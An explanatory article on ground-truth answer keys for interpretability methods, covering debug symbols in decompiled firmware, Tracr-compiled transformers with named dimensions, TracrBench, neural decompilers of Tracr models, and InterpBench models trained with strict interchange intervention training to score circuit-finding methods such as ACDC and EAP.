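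Won and colleagues tested firmware from several vendors that runs on microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as sensors. With Ghidra's output, the best F1 for variable names was 0.20, compared with 0.24 on REBench's unoptimised ARM programs and 0.13 to 0.14 on the optimised ones. Variable names therefore seem to carry over fairly well to this firmware, perhaps because programmers use similar ones everywhere.

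Scores were lower for function names. The best F1 with Ghidra was 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 on REBench's ARM programs. Won and colleagues cite functions such as `HAL_delay`, which is common in device firmware but absent from their training data. The test is small and still depends on firmware for which correct names exist, so it may provide little evidence about a manufacturer's private code.

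Another difficulty is obfuscation, the deliberate rewriting of a program to make it hard to analyse. Malware authors often do this, and Abusabha and Hwang list it among the things that make decompilation harder. REBench does not yet include heavily obfuscated binaries, and Won and colleagues leave them to future versions. A tester could run an open-source program through an obfuscator and keep the original names, but an obfuscator that splits or merges variables would cause the same matching problems as an optimising compiler, and probably worse ones.

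### Unit, behaviour and name

Debug symbols very reliably identify functions that have their own start address. They identify variables reliably in unoptimised code, but less reliably after optimisation, when a variable may have no location or an incorrect one. Even then, a tester can often find out what went wrong by inspecting the instructions.

A program's behaviour depends on its machine code, not its debug symbols. A tester can run the stripped program or read its instructions to check whether a function transfers money, and can then correct a bad reference name. This takes time, and people who build large benchmarks rarely do it.

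The name is the least certain of the three. The records contain the name the programmer chose, which is good evidence of what the code is for, but other names can also be right. If a tool recovers a specific name from code that its model has never seen, it has very probably extracted some real information about that code. If its guess differs from the original, someone has to compare both names with the code before counting the guess as a mistake.

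## Tracr: transformers compiled from written programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a working transformer. The researcher knows in advance what every layer calculates and what every dimension of the residual stream stores. The compiler also names each dimension, which makes a compiled transformer the closest counterpart to a program with debug symbols.

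### The RASP language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the language, in which each operation corresponds to part of a transformer. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the information at each position separately.

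Most variables in RASP are sequence operations, or s-ops. An s-op takes the input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. On the input "hello", the basic s-op `tokens` returns the letters and `indices` returns their positions, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation changes each value without using values from other positions, as an MLP layer does. For example, `3*indices` returns 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

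Two further operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together correspond to an attention layer. `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a grid of ones and zeros, called a selector, that records which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` then averages an s-op's values over the selected positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the third position selects the first two, its result is 15. A position that selects nothing gets 0.

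Weiss and colleagues could use a RASP program to work out how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need (an attention head is one of several units in a layer that each apply their own pattern). They then had to train the weights. Tracr calculates the weights from the program, without training.

### From program to weights in six steps

The main example in Lindner and colleagues' paper is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position, it calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

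```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it as follows:

1. It turns the program into a graph. `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.
2. It works out which values each s-op can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. With only the letters x and y and at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
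3. It translates each part of the graph separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each calculation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each s-op and connects the blocks to those parts.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

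Before the last step, the model is written in Craft, an intermediate language that Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language. DeepMind describes Craft in the Tracr documentation as a small linear algebra library "with named dimensions". A numerical variable such as `is_x` gets one dimension with the variable's name. A categorical variable gets one for each possible value, so `tokens` becomes `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and so on, and only the dimension for the current value is 1. The names also show how the model encodes a variable, much as DWARF records a variable's type.

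The weight matrices contain only numbers, so a tester can give them to a labelling method and keep the Craft names as the answer key. Unlike in REBench, the tester doesn't need to match two versions of the code, because each name already belongs to a particular dimension.

### Running the program on x a c x

On the input x a c x, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The selector `prevs` makes each position read from itself and everything before it, and `aggregate` averages `is_x` over those positions:

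| Position | Token | Positions selected | Values of `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The attention head has to produce these averages with softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the score. By default, Tracr gives a selected position a score of 100 and an unselected one a score of 0. It also places a marker at the beginning of every sequence, which here has a score of 50. At the token c, each of the three selected positions therefore gets this weight:

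e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 1/3

The marker matters only when a position selects nothing else, because softmax can't make all the weights zero.

The compiled model has four layers. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They are there only because the architecture requires attention and MLP layers to alternate, starting with attention. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`.

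Lindner and colleagues show the contents of all 14 dimensions after each layer. Twelve of them hold the input embeddings. These are the final values, with the dimensions numbered in alphabetical order of their names:

| Dimension | Values on x, a, c, x | Written by | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | second attention layer | `frac_prevs` |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | input | `indices:0` |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | input | `indices:1` |
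| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | input | `indices:2` |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | input | `indices:3` |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | input | `indices:4` |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | first MLP layer | `is_x` |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | input | `one` |
| 9 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | input | `tokens:a` |
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | input | `tokens:b` |
| 11 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | input | `tokens:bos` |
| 12 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | input | `tokens:c` |
| 13 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | input | `tokens:pad` |
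| 14 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | input | `tokens:x` |

`tokens:bos` is 1 only at the marker that begins the sequence.

### What a labelling method would see

Without the last column, a labelling method would have to find a description for each row of numbers. Some descriptions are easy to find once the method has seen a few more inputs. For example, dimension 9 is active on every "a" and nothing else.

`frac_prevs` is harder to label. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every token so far is an x, so a method that uses only the strongest activations would find only x tokens and might choose the label "the token x". A simulator given this label would predict 1, 0, 0, 1 on the example input, which has a correlation of 0.67 with the real values. This score is fairly high, although the label omits the fraction that the variable computes and so can't explain why the second x has the same value as the a.

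Dimensions 7 and 14 present a different problem because their final values match on every input. "The token is x" correctly describes when either is active, but they have different effects. If an experimenter set `is_x` to 1 at the token a, the second attention layer would average 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output would become 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. Setting `tokens:x` to 1 at the same point would change nothing, since no later layer reads it. A tester can predict both outcomes from the program, and so can also score a label's description of effects.

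A tester can also check behaviour exhaustively. With a vocabulary of a, b, c and x, there are only 340 possible inputs of one to four tokens, whereas a label for a language model's feature has to hold for more text than anyone could try. But a small vocabulary can make different descriptions equivalent. "The token is x" and "the token is not a, b or c" fit `is_x` equally well on all 340 inputs, and only the program shows which one the programmer meant.

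The names are no better than the variable names programmers usually choose. `frac_prevs` leaves out x, and "prevs" suggests only the earlier tokens, although the program also counts the current one. `one` gives the dimension's value but not its purpose, which is to supply a constant for layers that use one. A fair test would therefore compare a label with the line of code that defines the variable, or with a sentence someone has written based on that line.

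Some names in the program have no dimension. For example, `prevs` exists only as the pattern of an attention head, so it would be the right answer for a method that labels heads. Some dimensions also have names that don't come from the program. In a program that sorts numbers, Tracr adds a dimension called `target_pos_80_selector_width_attn_output`. It holds an intermediate result, 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of positions a selector picks. If w is 2, the dimension holds 1/3, and the next MLP layer turns this back into 2. No programmer chose that name, just as no programmer chose names for the extra variables that a decompiler creates. Unlike those variables, though, this dimension has a role that Tracr's design explains exactly.

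### Why compiled models are an unusual test

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions and reserves them in every layer, even those that don't use it. The dimensions are orthogonal, so changing one variable doesn't change the others. A model with this layout has no polysemantic neurons or superposition, so a method that describes one dimension at a time could score well on it and still fail on a trained network.

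Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream as a simple remedy. Each dimension would then mix several variables, and the model would compute the same output if the weights were adjusted to match. A labelling method would first have to find the directions that represent the variables. But those directions would still be orthogonal, and there would still be at least as many dimensions as features.

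The weights are also unusual in that most are zero, because each block reads and writes only a few dimensions. Unlike most transformers, Tracr models have no layer normalisation, which would rescale the activations at each position before a layer reads them. The value of `frac_prevs` therefore stays at exactly 1/3 wherever the program computes 1/3.

An SAE might merge two variables into one feature even in a model this simple. At every x, once the first MLP layer has run, `is_x` and `tokens:x` are both 1. An SAE with a separate direction for each would have a total activity of 2 for this pair. One diagonal direction of length 1 could reconstruct both values with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total activity would favour the single direction, so the tester would have two correct names for one feature.

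The scheme also takes up a lot of space. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes an attempt to use Tracr to build a transformer that solves logic problems. Tracr needed a separate dimension for every possible position. For an operation on two such variables, it built a table of every pair of values, so two variables with 100 values each would need 10,000 entries. The researchers wrote their own compiler instead.

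Some limits come from RASP. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and many of its components make some tokens slightly more or less likely. RASP programs instead calculate definite values, and a selector can only choose a position or ignore it. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since RASP is limited to tasks a person knows how to program.

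For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". It is less clear what a failure means. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret these simpler ones, but Lindner and colleagues allow that some methods may rely on properties that only real models have. Their caution seems justified for labelling methods, which usually depend on a language model's knowledge of ordinary text. That knowledge would help little with strings such as x a c x. If a method fails on compiled models, a tester should find out why before rejecting it.

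### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. They trained a matrix W that maps each of the original D dimensions to a direction in a smaller space of d dimensions. The compressed model applies W when a layer writes to the residual stream and W's transpose when a layer reads from it. The other weights stay as Tracr calculated them.

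Training minimises the average over inputs of two terms with equal weight:

L = L_out + L_layer

L_layer = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²

L_out measures how far the compressed model's final output is from the original's. In L_layer, hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ(x) is the corresponding output in the compressed one. L_layer is meant to keep the calculation the same at every step, because the compressed model could otherwise learn another way to reach the right answer.

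The `frac_prevs` model performed essentially as well with six dimensions as with the original 14. Lindner and colleagues examined how the model represented each variable when it had eight. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the task needs, mostly had their own dimensions. The model had dropped `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c`, because the task only requires distinguishing x from other tokens. The position dimensions overlapped. Only one is active at any position, so they interfere with each other less than variables that are active together.

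`is_x` and `tokens:x` also shared part of their space, although they are active at the same time. Lindner and colleagues think this happens because the two variables carry nearly the same information. This was a new observation, since earlier toy models of superposition had mostly used independent features. It matters for labels because a direction that represents two variables has no single correct name, even though the experimenter knows both variables.

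Compression can also make the names wrong. The sorting program finds each number's place in the sorted sequence by counting how many numbers are smaller. In the input 3 5 4 2, two numbers are smaller than 4, so it belongs at position 2, counting from zero. Tracr stores this position in `target_pos`, which has a separate dimension for each position. The compressed model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The compressed model seemed to have replaced the separate dimensions with one number that encodes the position.

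Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth after compression. The label "this number belongs at position 2" would be correct for a dimension of the original model but wrong for the compressed one. Optimising compilers cause the same difficulty for debug symbols, but with Tracr a tester can at least compare the two models layer by layer and exclude the layers that have diverged.

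### TracrBench

A benchmark needs many programs, and RASP is awkward to write. It has no loops that depend on the input, so even sorting requires counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121 programs and their compiled transformers. They first asked a version of GPT-4 to write all the programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest themselves.

They set 20 programs aside as examples for the prompt and tested language models on the other 101. To count as correct, a program had to compile and run, give the right output on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own checks, and produce a transformer that also gave the right output. With up to five attempts at each task, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 57 correct programs. It succeeded on 96% of the same tasks in Python. These results measure how well models from 2024 could write RASP, not how well any interpretability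 method works. Newer models would probably do better.

TracrBench also describes in English what each program does, such as replacing every element with its position in the sequence. This description could serve as a reference for a description of the whole network, but it would not establish the correct labels for the variables inside, which a feature-labelling method has to provide.

Even these descriptions need checking. One program is supposed to test whether each number is prime. The version Thurnherr and Scheurer print as an example tries divisors from 2 up to, but not including, half the number. For 4 there are no divisors to try, so the program counts it as prime. It also counts 1 as prime. On a vocabulary of the numbers 1 to 5, it would therefore answer "prime" every time. A label describing that behavior would be correct about the network but wrong according to the benchmark's description.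 The tester can find the mismatch by reading the code, as with a misleadingly named function in an ordinary program.

The same example shows that source code can describe a calculation that the network does not perform. When the inputs and outputs are categorical, Tracr compiles the test into a table that maps each possible number to an answer, so the transformer looks up the answer instead of dividing.

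### Recovering programs from weights

Several researchers have tried to reverse the compilation by training a neural network to predict the RASP program from a compiled transformer's weights. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at Cambridge, trained such a decompiler on randomly generated programs. It predicted 73% of the program tokens correctly but rarely reconstructed a whole program. Baker notes that fixed rules could translate Tracr's weights back into code, but only for models from Tracr. He chose a trained decompiler hoping that it would extend to more natural models.

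Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them. Their decompiler treats each weight matrix as one token and is based on the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They tested it on 1,000 further programs in two ways:

| Result | Given the correct program so far | Using its own output so far |
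|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | about 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Does the same as the original | 41% | 73% |

The right-hand column is the realistic test, because nobody decompiling an unknown model already has part of the answer. The decompiler did better there on two of the three measures. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that working from its own output let it stay consistent with its earlier choices.

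The gap between 26% and 73% arises because different programs can do the same thing. In one case, the original and decompiled programs apply different functions to a variable. One returns the absolute value, and the other returns the number itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The variable is a count and can't be negative, so both functions always give the same result, but a scorer who required the original text would reject the decompiled program.

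Repeated programs may have raised the results. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5% had exactly the same code as another. The test programs came from the same generator, and Thurnherr and Riesen do not describe removing those that also occur in the training data.

The decompiler also doesn't recover meaningful names. Its output consists of operations and numbered variables such as `var4`, and the random programs had no purpose that a name could describe. Thurnherr and Riesen admit that a person may need several minutes to work out what even a short program does. The decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiles, and those models have much sparser weights than trained ones. Decompiling an ordinarily trained transformer is harder, and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* addresses that task.

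### Tracr's names as an answer key

No published study appears to have scored written feature labels against Tracr's variable names. Researchers have used compiled models mainly to test methods that find circuits, and such a method can find the right circuit without describing any part of it in words. Lindner and colleagues mention an early example by Conmy and colleagues from 2023, and InterpBench, a later benchmark, also starts from Tracr programs.

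Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) make the closest use of the names in *Tracr-Injection*, where they transferred compiled programs into GPT-2 Large, an ordinary pretrained language model. They trained the model simultaneously to solve the program's task, keep its usual predictions on web text, and make its residual stream resemble the compiled model's after a linear projection. Because the compiled model's dimensions have names, researchers can use the projection to read the program's variables from GPT-2's activations.

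The three programs counted letters, added numbers and checked whether brackets balance. Accuracy on the test data was between 95.0% and 99.9%. The model also used the variables. Performance fell much more when Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the directions that encode the variables than when they added it to random directions.

The method could provide named directions inside a model that also processes ordinary language, a more realistic test than `frac_prevs`. But the names hold only for inputs close to the training data. The bracket checker was 98.5% accurate on sequences three times as long as those in training, but the counter was only 2.8% accurate on longer sequences and the adder 0.9% on four-digit sums. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably no longer represents the program's variables on such inputs. A label taken from the program could then be correct on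 familiar inputs and wrong on others, and a tester would have to find where it stops being correct.

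## InterpBench: transformers trained to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the known mechanism of a Tracr model without its unusual weights. They start with random weights and train a transformer by gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, to do the same task as a compiled transformer in the same way. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers made like this, each with a circuit that serves as the answer key.

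As with the compressed Tracr models, correct outputs alone would not guarantee that the transformer uses the intended circuit, so training must also control its internal computations.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

The control comes from interchange interventions. The experimenter runs a network on one input, the source, and stores one component's activation. They then run the network on another input, the base, and replace that component's activation with the stored one.

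*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. The network could add a and b first, or b and c first. Both orders give the same sum, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 10, 20, 40. A component that holds a + b has the value 3 on the base and 30 on the source. If the experimenter puts the 30 into the base run, the network should output 30 + 3 = 33. If the component holds b + c instead, its value changes from 5 to 60 and the output should be 1 + 60 = 61.

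Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this test into a training objective. The experimenter writes a high-level model, such as the two additions, and decides which component of the network should carry each intermediate value. Training repeatedly makes the same swap in both models and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer. In InterpBench, the high-level model is usually a Tracr transformer, and the components are whole attention heads and MLP layers.

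Gupta and colleagues added a term and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Let N be the network, H the high-level model, b the base, s the source and y the correct output for the base. V is a component with an assigned role and U is one without. The three terms are:

L_behaviour = Loss(N(b), y)

L_interchange = Loss(N(b, V from s), H(b, V from s))

L_strictness = Loss(N(b, U from s), y)

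Loss is the squared error for tasks with numerical outputs and cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for categories, for the rest. In the addition example, the three terms ask for these outputs:

| Term | Component swapped | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | none | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Interchange | the one assigned to a + b | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| Strictness | one with no assigned role | 6 |

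### The fault that strictness corrects

IIT without the strictness term never swaps a component that has no role in the intended circuit, so such a component can still contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2. It has three components, and only one belongs to the intended circuit.

For example, the circuit component might output 3x, while one spare component outputs x and the other outputs 2 − x, so that the sum is 3x + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the circuit component gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the high-level model's output for 5. The network therefore passes both the behaviour test and the interchange test. But swapping the first spare component gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 when the answer should still be 5, an error that the strictness term penalises. A researcher who relied on the answer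 key would wrongly believe that this component does nothing.

Gupta and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they swapped each component in turn and counted how often the output changed. In transformers trained with plain IIT, swapping a component outside the circuit often changed the output. In the SIIT models it almost never did, and in the 16 main models no such swap changed more than 9% of outputs. In 11 of those 16, swapping any component inside the circuit changed practically every output.

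One exception is the model that copies its input, where at least one component in the official circuit has an effect that rounds to zero. A circuit-finding method that correctly left this component out would get a lower score.

### The 86 models

Of the 86 models, 85 follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and Gupta and colleagues took the other 59 from TracrBench. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, classifying tokens as rare or frequent, and `frac_prevs`, the running fraction of x's from the previous section. Tracr models usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The trained models have up to four, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. The heads that get a role in the circuit are chosen at random within each layer.

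The remaining model does indirect object identification (IOI), a task that researchers have studied closely in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the network should continue with "Mary". In the simplified circuit that Gupta and colleagues used, one step finds the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third makes every name except the repeated one more likely.

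GPT-2 Small has a published circuit for this task, and earlier studies had used it as ground truth. Gupta and colleagues measured how well it separates the components that matter from the rest. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed 2.8% of outputs on average, and swapping one outside it changed 0.9%, but some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. Swapping the first MLP layer, which the original analysis did not study, changed 99.9% of outputs. The published circuit is researchers' interpretation of their experiments, so scoring a method against it partly measures agreement with those researchers.

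Most published results on InterpBench concern 16 main models. Gupta and colleagues trained each of them until it reached 100% on two measures, tested on inputs held out from training. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the network gives the same output as the high-level model. Strict interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Many of the 69 models they added later fall just short of 100%. For example, the one that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.62% on the strict measure.

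The two requirements trade off against each other. In a test on four tasks, a low weight on the strictness term reduced strict accuracy, and a high weight reduced interchange accuracy. Results also varied between random starting points, a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 further programs from TracrBench and kept only the eight models that passed their check. Unlike a compiler, which always produces a network that follows the program, this training often fails, so the experimenter has to test every result.

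### What happens when unused components are switched off

Experimenters can also test a component by ablation, replacing its activation with a fixed value, either its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or zero (zero ablation). Gupta and colleagues used both as a check, since the models had been trained only on swaps.

Under mean ablation of single components, only those in the circuit had a noticeable effect. Under zero ablation, components outside the circuit still had no effect in eight of the 16 main models, but some did in the other eight. Zeroing one unused head in the last layer of the `frac_prevs` model changed about 42% of outputs. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, the median effect of an unused component was 75%. In a spam detector, zeroing the circuit's component changed no outputs, while zeroing a component outside it changed up to 10%.

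The strictness term allows this because it requires that swapping an unused component's value have no effect, and a component that always outputs the same number meets this requirement. In the 3x + 2 example, SIIT would allow a circuit component that outputs 3x and a spare one that always outputs 2. Swapping the spare component's value or replacing it with its average leaves the 2 in place, but setting it to zero removes the 2, so the answer for x = 1 falls from 5 to 3.

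Gupta and colleagues found that most unused components with large effects vary little, which fits this explanation, but they could not explain every case. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true". They also note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable, because zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use.

Mean-ablating every unused component at once left accuracy at 100% for two of the models but lowered it to 64% for one that repeats tokens, 53% for the bracket model and 0% for `frac_prevs`. The 0% is partly due to the scoring, which counts a numerical output as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy rises to 84%, but an error of 0.25 is large when the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1.

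The original training procedure may be responsible, since it swapped only one unused component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that this allows backup behaviour. Suppose two spare heads both copy the work of a circuit head. When training swaps one spare head, the other is still intact, and a later layer could learn to ignore the head whose output differs. They therefore swapped each unused component with a probability of 50%, so that the network sometimes has to work without any of them. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 later models, but the 16 main models still come from the older procedure.

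### How closely the models resemble ordinary ones

To test realism, Gupta and colleagues also trained transformers on the same tasks in the ordinary way, with no constraint on the mechanism. They compared these with the other types of model in two ways. One was to measure the KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) between the weight distributions in an MLP layer of the `frac_prevs` model.

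The other comparison used ACDC, a method for finding circuits. At a range of thresholds, InterpBench mean-ablated everything ACDC had rejected and recorded the network's accuracy. It then calculated how closely the accuracies of each type of network correlated with those of the ordinary networks, averaged over five tasks.

| Type of model | Difference in weights from an ordinary model | Correlation with an ordinary model |
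|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Plain IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The SIIT models are much closer to ordinary models than Tracr's are. Plain IIT does slightly better than SIIT on both measures, perhaps because it leaves the unused components free to behave as they would in any trained network. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap too small to support a conclusion. If the gap is real, making the ground truth more accurate also makes the models slightly less realistic.

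The comparison models are also tiny networks trained on the same artificial tasks. The results show that SIIT leaves few visible traces in the weights, but not that a network trained only to compute `frac_prevs` resembles a language model. In the correlation test, the SIIT models had the same architecture as the Tracr ones and lacked the extra heads that the benchmark models have.

### Comparing methods that find circuits

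The benchmark's main purpose is to score methods that search for circuits. These methods treat a transformer as a graph, in which heads and MLP layers are the nodes and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote. Gupta and colleagues tested five:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement hardly changes the result.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the nodes that keeps the output right with as few nodes as possible.
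- An edgewise version learns the mask over edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how much the error changes when an activation changes slightly.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several points between two inputs.

For each method and task, they calculated an AUROC, which measures how well the method separates edges in the circuit from edges outside it. They then compared ACDC with the other methods across the 16 main models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

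| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat node-based subnetwork probing. An earlier evaluation by Conmy and colleagues, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC's advantage over edgewise subnetwork probing is statistically significant but very small. Its results cannot be distinguished from those of EAP with integrated gradients, although 16 tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good.

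The ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues inspected the SIIT models and found that their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until both intervention accuracies reached 100%. EAP estimates the effect of an edge by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient:

estimated effect ≈ (source activation − base activation) × gradient of the error

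If a network assigns almost all the probability to one answer, a slight change in an activation barely affects the error, and the gradient is close to zero even for an edge that matters. ACDC doesn't have this problem because it replaces the activation and measures the effect. Integrated gradients can detect a change that occurs further along the path between the two inputs. Subnetwork probing also depends on gradients, which could explain its poor result. Someone who chose ACDC because of this comparison might therefore be relying on a side effect of SIIT.

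### Results from later studies

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this point in *MIB*, a broader benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained their own IOI model in the style of InterpBench and scored methods against its known circuit. They also ran the methods on the same task in ordinary language models, where no one knows the true circuit. In those models, they measured how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is replaced, averaged over many circuit sizes. The best score on this measure is 0.

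| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Here EAP does fairly well on the model with the known circuit, so SIIT does not always put EAP at a disadvantage. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each edge directly, gives the best result on GPT-2 Small but scores far below random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss the effect of removing several together. Information flow routes, which link components whose outputs and inputs are similar,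 score about as well as EAP on the known circuit but much worse on GPT-2 Small.

These columns measure different things, so they need not agree. A method could find edges that reproduce a model's behaviour without finding the edges the model uses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studied this gap by using the known circuits in *InterpBench* models to build pairs of equal-sized candidates, one of which was known to be worse. The worse candidate sometimes did better on the usual score, which is often all that researchers have for ordinary models. The paper attributes this to the distortion caused by running a circuit without the rest of its network, and tests that explanation by restoring selected signals from the intact model.

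Other studies have used the known circuits to look at the kinds of mistakes methods make. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster method, CircuitLasso, and counts the edges that CircuitLasso and two versions of EAP got wrong on the 16 main models. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were missing edges, not false ones. CircuitLasso had the same average number of errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 of the 16 models. The network may hardly use some of the missing edges, as in the copying model, but the study does not report how many.

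Tan and colleagues used the known circuits for training as well as testing. They trained a graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as its input, on circuits from 25 combinations of model and task, then tested whether it could find the circuits in 16 others. The median AUROC was 0.946. When they removed the connections that let the network compare neighbouring edges, the median was still 0.926.

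Tools that name variables learn from debug symbols in much the same way. But they learn from ordinary programs, whereas every circuit in this training set comes from SIIT. The graph network could learn to recognise traces of SIIT that an ordinary model would lack, such as components that are almost constant. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such semi-synthetic models.

SIIT can also produce many different networks with the same known mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trained transformers with two to six layers, two to eight heads and 32 to 2,048 dimensions to follow a single program. Because the mechanism of each network is known, researchers can use pairs of them to test a method for deciding whether two networks work in the same way.

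### Several circuits through one MLP

Gupta and colleagues state several limits of their benchmark. Each model does only one task, while a language model does many at once. They did not test sparse autoencoders, because models this small have too few features for the results to mean much. The answer key covers only whole heads and MLP layers, so it shows that the first MLP layer of the `frac_prevs` model carries `is_x`, but not which direction in the layer's output represents it. A feature label applies to a smaller unit, such as a direction, and Gupta and colleagues propose training on such directions in future.

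Anders and Garriga-Alonso worked on the first two limits. They wanted neurons that are polysemantic and whose roles are nevertheless known, so they trained single transformers to do more than one task, with several circuits running through the same MLP layer. They built four tasks by hand:

- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced
- deciding whether it has more opening than closing brackets
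- removing tokens that repeat the one before
- removing tokens that have appeared anywhere earlier

To combine tasks, InterpBench starts each input with a token that identifies the task and assigns one attention head to read it. The circuits share MLP layers but not attention heads.

With more than one task, a swap can introduce a letter into a circuit that has no rule for letters, for example when the base comes from a bracket task and the source from a task on letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary. Even with the bracket task alone, random strings are almost never balanced, so a network could be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". The two researchers therefore built a dataset in which balanced strings and each kind of failure were common. This also made a swap more likely to change the answer and so give the network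 something to learn from.

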